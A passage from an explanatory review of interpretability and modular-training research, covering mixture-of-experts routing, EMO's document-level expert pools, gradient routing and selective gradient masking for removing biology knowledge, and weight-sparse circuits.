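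In their view, earlier comparisons were wrong to treat each entry of the MLP block's output, after its second matrix, as a neuron. Circuits made of these entries had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made of the activations between the block's two matrices. The likely reason is that the block applies its nonlinear function to each of those activations separately. Rotating them before this step would change the result, so the individual neurons matter to the computation. The block's output is added directly to the running sum, where no single entry has a special role.

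This partly reconciles the neuron results with those of Saha and colleagues, who took their language representations from the output of a late layer, averaged over the sentence. A rotation should help there. In their recurrent networks, softplus produced specialised neurons but tanh didn't, so a nonlinear function doesn't guarantee them. We don't yet know whether rank-one parts improve on neurons inside MLP blocks, because Braun and colleagues mainly compared theirs with transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders.

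Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of just one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 similar questions. But changing the "state" group didn't alter the top answer, and one neuron in the "say Austin" group was described as "words ending in 'un'".

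The neurons in a small circuit for one task can also do other things. When Veloso and Schütze removed 50 neurons that influenced gender stereotypes, the model also lost some factual knowledge about gender. The stereotypes and the knowledge could share a computation, or they could lie along different directions in the same 50 neurons. Removing whole neurons can't distinguish between these possibilities.

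## Can a network be trained so that its parts work alone?

Nothing in ordinary training pushes a model to store its knowledge of gender and its gender stereotypes in different neurons, or to make any group of neurons work without the others. Some researchers have therefore changed the training so that the parts they want to keep or remove are separate from the start.

### Experts and their router

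In a mixture-of-experts model, many small experts take the place of each MLP block, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The router is a matrix P with one row per expert. It multiplies the token's normalised running sum h by P, which gives each expert a score, and converts the scores into probabilities p that add up to 1. The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities:

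output = Σ pᵢEᵢ(h), summed over the k chosen experts

A mixture-of-experts model can have far more weights than it uses on any one token. Some of these models also have a shared expert that runs for every token.

Each token thus already runs on a small part of the network, and researchers have often observed that texts on different subjects tend to activate different experts. One might expect a model to still do mathematics if only its mathematics experts were kept.

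In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) sorted tokens from 12,000 documents into 32 groups according to which experts the router favoured. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the groups had descriptions such as "prepositions", "proper names" and "definite articles". An expert for prepositions is specialised, but text on every subject needs it. Even a mathematics problem contains "the", "of" and commas, so a single document uses experts from many groups.

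### Routing follows geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain why experts need not match subjects. Because the router only multiplies by a matrix,

‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

The left side is the distance between two tokens' expert scores, ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ is the distance between their running sums, and ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a distance. Tokens with nearly the same running sum therefore get nearly the same scores. (The paper proves a tighter version that counts mainly the directions in which real texts vary.) Two very different tokens can also get the same experts if they differ only in directions the router ignores. Whether two texts on one subject share experts therefore depends on how similar the model makes their running sums, and nobody fully understands how models arrange those sums.

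To see how well experts match content, the team ran solutions to 30 mathematics competition problems, written by 60 models, through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of the routing. The lists for two models' solutions to the same problem overlapped by about 60%, roughly the same as for one model's solutions to two different problems, so changing the writer affected which experts were used about as much as changing the problem did.

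Another of their experiments shows how removal tests can mislead. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the same experts were used to read a hard exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The team used a single handwritten paragraph to choose 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, and removed the rest. The model's prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts from four subjects, but it rose substantially when the text also included answers to the prompts. Testing only on prompts would have suggested that the other 20 experts hardly mattered. The effect may be limited to models that begin every answer with similar reasoning, because the team didn't find a comparable effect in a model without such reasoning.

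### A shared pool for each document

EMO is a mixture-of-experts model that Wang, Bhagia and Min trained so that groups of experts would work alone. They assumed that most documents stick to one subject, and routed all the tokens in a document to experts from the same limited pool.

To form the pool D, the router's probabilities are averaged over the document, and the d experts with the highest averages go in. The probabilities for each token then become

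p̂(i) = p(i) / Σ p(j) over all j in D, if expert i is in D
p̂(i) = 0 otherwise

Suppose the router gives five experts probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 for some token, and each token uses two experts. Normally the token would use the first two. If the document's pool contains only the first, third and fourth, their probabilities become 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15, and the token uses the first and third. Training then improves the third expert on a token that the second would otherwise have processed. A pool shared by many medical documents therefore has to learn to handle prepositions as well as medicine.

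Nobody labels the documents by subject. Training normally includes a load-balancing penalty, which pushes the model to use all its experts equally. Computing this penalty over only a few documents at a time pushes each document's tokens towards many experts, which works against the pool. EMO computes it over a much larger batch, so that different documents can use different experts.

They also drew the pool size d at random for each document, between 8 and the number of experts available to the router. In a shorter training run with a fixed pool of 32, the model scored 36.6 on a general knowledge exam with 32 experts but only 33.6 with all 128, because it had adapted to that one size. With random sizes, it scored 37.0 with 32 experts and 38.1 with all 128.

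### How much a quarter of the experts can do

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any token. Each layer has 128 experts, and each token uses eight. The team trained it on a trillion tokens and, for comparison, trained an ordinary model with the same architecture on the same data.

To isolate a subject, they ran a few sample questions through the model, ranked the experts in each layer by average probability, and kept only the top ones. The rest of the model, including the attention heads, stayed on. This doesn't need a replacement value, because the router chooses among the remaining experts.

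With only 25% of the experts kept, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on average, and the ordinary model lost 10. With 12.5% kept, EMO lost 3 points and the ordinary model lost 15. These losses are a larger fraction of the score once the points expected from guessing are removed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, the full models score only about 42%, and guessing among the four options would give 25%. The next table subtracts those 25 points, just as the faithfulness formula subtracts its baseline.

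| Experts kept per layer | EMO's MMLU score | Points above guessing | Share of the full model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 17.8 | 100% |
| 64 | 42.5 | 17.5 | 98% |
| 32 | 41.4 | 16.4 | 92% |
| 16 | 39.9 | 14.9 | 84% |
| 8 | 36.1 | 11.1 | 62% |

The ordinary model starts at 42.4. Losing 10 points would leave it with 43% of its lead over guessing, and losing 15 would leave 14%.

The model also had little knowledge to preserve. If it either knows an answer or guesses blindly, its score of 42.8% means that it knows about 24% of the answers. The experiment doesn't show whether a quarter of the experts would be enough for a model that knew most of the answers.

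As a control, the team also picked experts at random. Scores quickly fell to the level of guessing as the number of experts shrank, so EMO's performance depends on which experts are kept. A single sample question was enough to choose the experts well when the prompt included worked examples. For the ordinary model, a more elaborate selection method helped when many experts remained but did not prevent the collapse, so poor selection probably doesn't explain the difference between the models.

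EMO's experts also divide up text differently. Its token groups had descriptions such as "health, medical & wellness" and "US politics & elections". On MMLU, EMO's small groups of experts matched or beat small models trained from scratch on all but the catch-all category, which has no single subject, where they did worse. This would be expected if each group covers particular subjects. A better test would be to run history questions on the experts chosen for mathematics.

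All of this evidence concerns whether part of the network is sufficient on its own. The team mentions switching off experts for unwanted subjects as a possible future use, but that would require evidence about what the network can still do when those experts are removed.

Training for separation slightly lowered the full model's scores on most tests. The full EMO model scored slightly below the ordinary one on four of five sets of tests, including 12.0 against 13.9 on school mathematics problems, and slightly above it on MMLU. The geometric argument still applies to EMO because its router is also a matrix. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick say that routing shouldn't be expected to match human categories "unless an explicit objective is introduced", and the document pool is close to being such an objective.

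### Choosing which weights learn from which texts

The pool rule leaves it to training to decide what each expert learns. Gradient routing lets the researcher decide. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, changed the backward pass, which computes the gradients of the error L. They multiply the signal along each connection by a number α that depends on the training example:

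∂̃L/∂̃v = Σ α(v,u) × ∂̃L/∂̃u × ∂u/∂v, summed over every node u that v feeds into

The tildes mark the altered gradients. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0, node v learns nothing from this example through that connection. The forward pass stays the same, so the whole network still contributes to each prediction, but only the chosen region learns from the example.

In their main experiment with language models, they tried to confine knowledge about forests to a part of the network that could be removed. They trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories, a fifth of which contained words such as "forest" or "tree". They added extra neurons to some layers, and on selected words in the forest stories they reduced or reversed learning in those layers' original neurons. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and then repaired some of the damage by training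 the model briefly on the other stories.

The obvious alternative is data filtering, which trains a model without the forest stories. When every forest story was labelled, filtering was the hardest method to undo by retraining on 64 of them. But when some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, both before and after retraining. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew as the team routed more text.

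Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. A filter leaves unlabelled forest stories in the training data, and the model learns from them as usual. Under gradient routing, training on the labelled stories first creates forest neurons in the reserved region. Those neurons also become active on unlabelled forest stories and reduce the error there, so the other neurons have less to learn. In a related experiment, the team confined learning about the word "California" to one entry of the running sum, and that entry also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

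The method was imprecise in a larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters. The team routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table shows how much the model's loss rose after they removed those neurons.

| Stage | Biology texts | General web text |
|---|---|---|
| Right after removal | +1.687 | +1.939 |
| After repair and retraining on two biology texts | +0.182 | +0.032 |

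A rise of 1.939 means that the typical probability of the right next token fell to about a seventh of its former value. At first, removal therefore hurt prediction more on general text than on biology, the opposite of a specific effect. Thirty-two steps of training on web text repaired most of the damage. After that, and even after the model had seen two biology texts again, the typical probability was down by about 17% on biology and 3% on general text. The gap was nearly as large when the team left out the 20 routed words, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those words.

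### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined this into selective gradient masking. It reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for the unwanted subject and treats the training texts in three ways:

- On texts labelled as the unwanted subject, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights learn.
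- On some of the other texts, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the network has to learn to manage without them.
- On all remaining texts, training proceeds as usual.

In the first case, the method calculates every gradient normally and then discards the ones for the unreserved weights, so the update is (∇reserved, 0). The earlier version blocked the signal at the activations, which distorted learning in the layers below and still let some unreserved weights learn.

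The team trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to make its knowledge of biology removable by reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for it. After they set these parts to zero, the model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles, including one whose training also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The loss of general ability was equivalent to training with 5–6% less compute.

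They then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles, and measured how long it took to become as good at biology as a model trained on everything. They included RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted texts.

| Model | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, then RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Trained without biology | 325 | 85 million |
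| Trained without biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

This is much better evidence than a low score after removal. If the rest of the network had kept a hidden copy of the biology, it should have recovered quickly, as the RMU model did. Instead, it relearned about as slowly as a network that had never seen the articles. Part of the delay may be due to the model's slightly lower general ability. When the team compared it with a filtered model of similar general ability, the two recovered at a similar rate in the later stages.

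Some knowledge leaks into the unreserved weights when texts lack labels. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens taught the unreserved weights as much as 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many, would teach an ordinary model. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But these models are tiny, and the team measured prediction loss instead of asking biology questions.

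EMO and selective gradient masking make different parts of a network work alone. EMO's chosen experts can answer questions without the other experts. With selective gradient masking, the network still works after one attention head and 64 neurons per layer are removed, but those removed parts could hardly answer a biology question by themselves.

### Several removable subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every MLP block. A text on one of these subjects always trains that subject's module, but trains the rest of the network only some of the time. To run the model without a subject, one switches off that subject's module.

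They measure the result by a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. In a small model trained on children's stories, with only the "Alien Encounters" module on, the ratio was 0.99 for stories of that type and 0.61 for stories about a deadline. A separate model trained without the deadline stories scored 0.65 on them, because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict them from other stories. Removing a module therefore can't be expected to bring the score down to zero, and the right comparison is a model that never saw the material.

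The same pattern held whichever module was on, so GRAM produces double dissociations by design. Its results stayed close to those of data filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened with model size.

These methods all require training a model from scratch. But in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge within mixture-of-experts models that were already trained. In each layer, they copied the eight experts that the model used most for biology texts relative to general texts. They then continued training so that biology texts changed only the copies, while general texts could pass only through the original experts. Finally, they removed the copies and applied a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

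In the model Qwen3.5, putting the removed experts back raised the score on a test of hazardous biology from 32.4% to 80.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Jin and colleagues conclude that the experts store the knowledge. Their results for another model, Intern-S2, make me doubt that the experts were the only place it was stored. Before the RMU step, removing the copied experts lowered Intern-S2's score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of random original experts left it at 78.9%. So the copied experts mattered for biology, but without them the model kept 72% of its lead over guessing. The RMU step then brought the score down to 29.6%.

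The removal also seems to last. After further training on general instructions, Qwen3.5 rose only to 42.8%, while a version treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But the copied experts were attached during this training and could absorb whatever the model relearned, and the team removed them again before the test. The comparison is therefore relevant to a developer who controls the training, but it doesn't show how much biology an outsider could recover by training the released model, which lacks those experts.

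### Setting most weights to zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead let training determine what each part learns. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept until, in the sparsest models, about one in a thousand remained. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the running sum, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

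The circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark is small enough to describe completely:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so positions further on attend to the opening mark.
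3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string. A positive value leads to a double mark and a negative one to a single mark.

The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Gao and colleagues count individual neurons and single entries of a head's keys and values as nodes, so a node is much smaller than a whole attention head. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. Some of these components also respond to other things in ordinary code.

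Across 20 simple tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. The sparse model's circuits passed tests in isolation, with the rest of the model frozen at its average values, and removing them severely hurt performance on the tasks.

Another circuit provides better evidence, because it led to a prediction about the complete model. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The average shrinks as the list gets longer, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

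Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, in both training and use. In a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

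### Small circuits can still mislead

A replication from February 2026, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly confirms that sparse models have smaller circuits. But it also shows that the search for those circuits, which learns a mask, could produce an ability the model had no reason to have. In a nonsense task, the next word had to be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

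Some circuits also worked differently from the model they came from. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The author searched for circuits using only sentences about a man and a woman, where choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person also works. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it wasn't relying on that shortcut, but many of the circuits failed completely.

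These searches replaced switched-off nodes with zeros, which gave smaller circuits than averages did, though the author suspects that averages would have given more faithful ones. The criticism applies to the search, not to sparse training. It means that sparsity makes a circuit easier to read but doesn't guarantee that the network uses it.

### What carries over to ordinary models

Claims about where a network stores knowledge are easier to test if the network was trained to keep that knowledge in chosen neurons. Shilov and colleagues knew which neurons should hold the biology knowledge before they removed any, so their result could not have come from searching for neurons whose removal had the desired effect. They could also compare the model after removal with one trained without biology, which is rarely possible for a large commercial model.

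The separation in these models comes from the training method, so it is no evidence that ordinary models have it. EMO's comparison suggests they don't, since the performance of an ordinary model with the same architecture and data collapsed when only a quarter of its experts were kept. After a further 50 billion tokens of training with document pools, that model lost 3.5 points on MMLU with a quarter of its experts and 6.9 with an eighth. It had become more separable, though less so than a model trained with pools throughout. Because the extra training changed how the model organises its knowledge, the result doesn't show where that knowledge was beforehand.

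Gao and colleagues tried to learn about a dense model without changing it. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They found the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and changed it from double to single. When they applied the translated change to the dense model, the probability of a single mark rose steeply. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model evidently represents the type of quotation mark in a way that the bridge can reach, but it may process that information through many more than nine connections.

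Models designed with separable parts may be more useful for checking the methods researchers use on ordinary models. Researchers could run a circuit search on the Wikipedia model before removing its biology neurons, without giving the search their locations, and see whether it finds them. The compiled Tracr models already allow this check for tiny programs, and the Wikipedia model would allow it for knowledge learned from real text.
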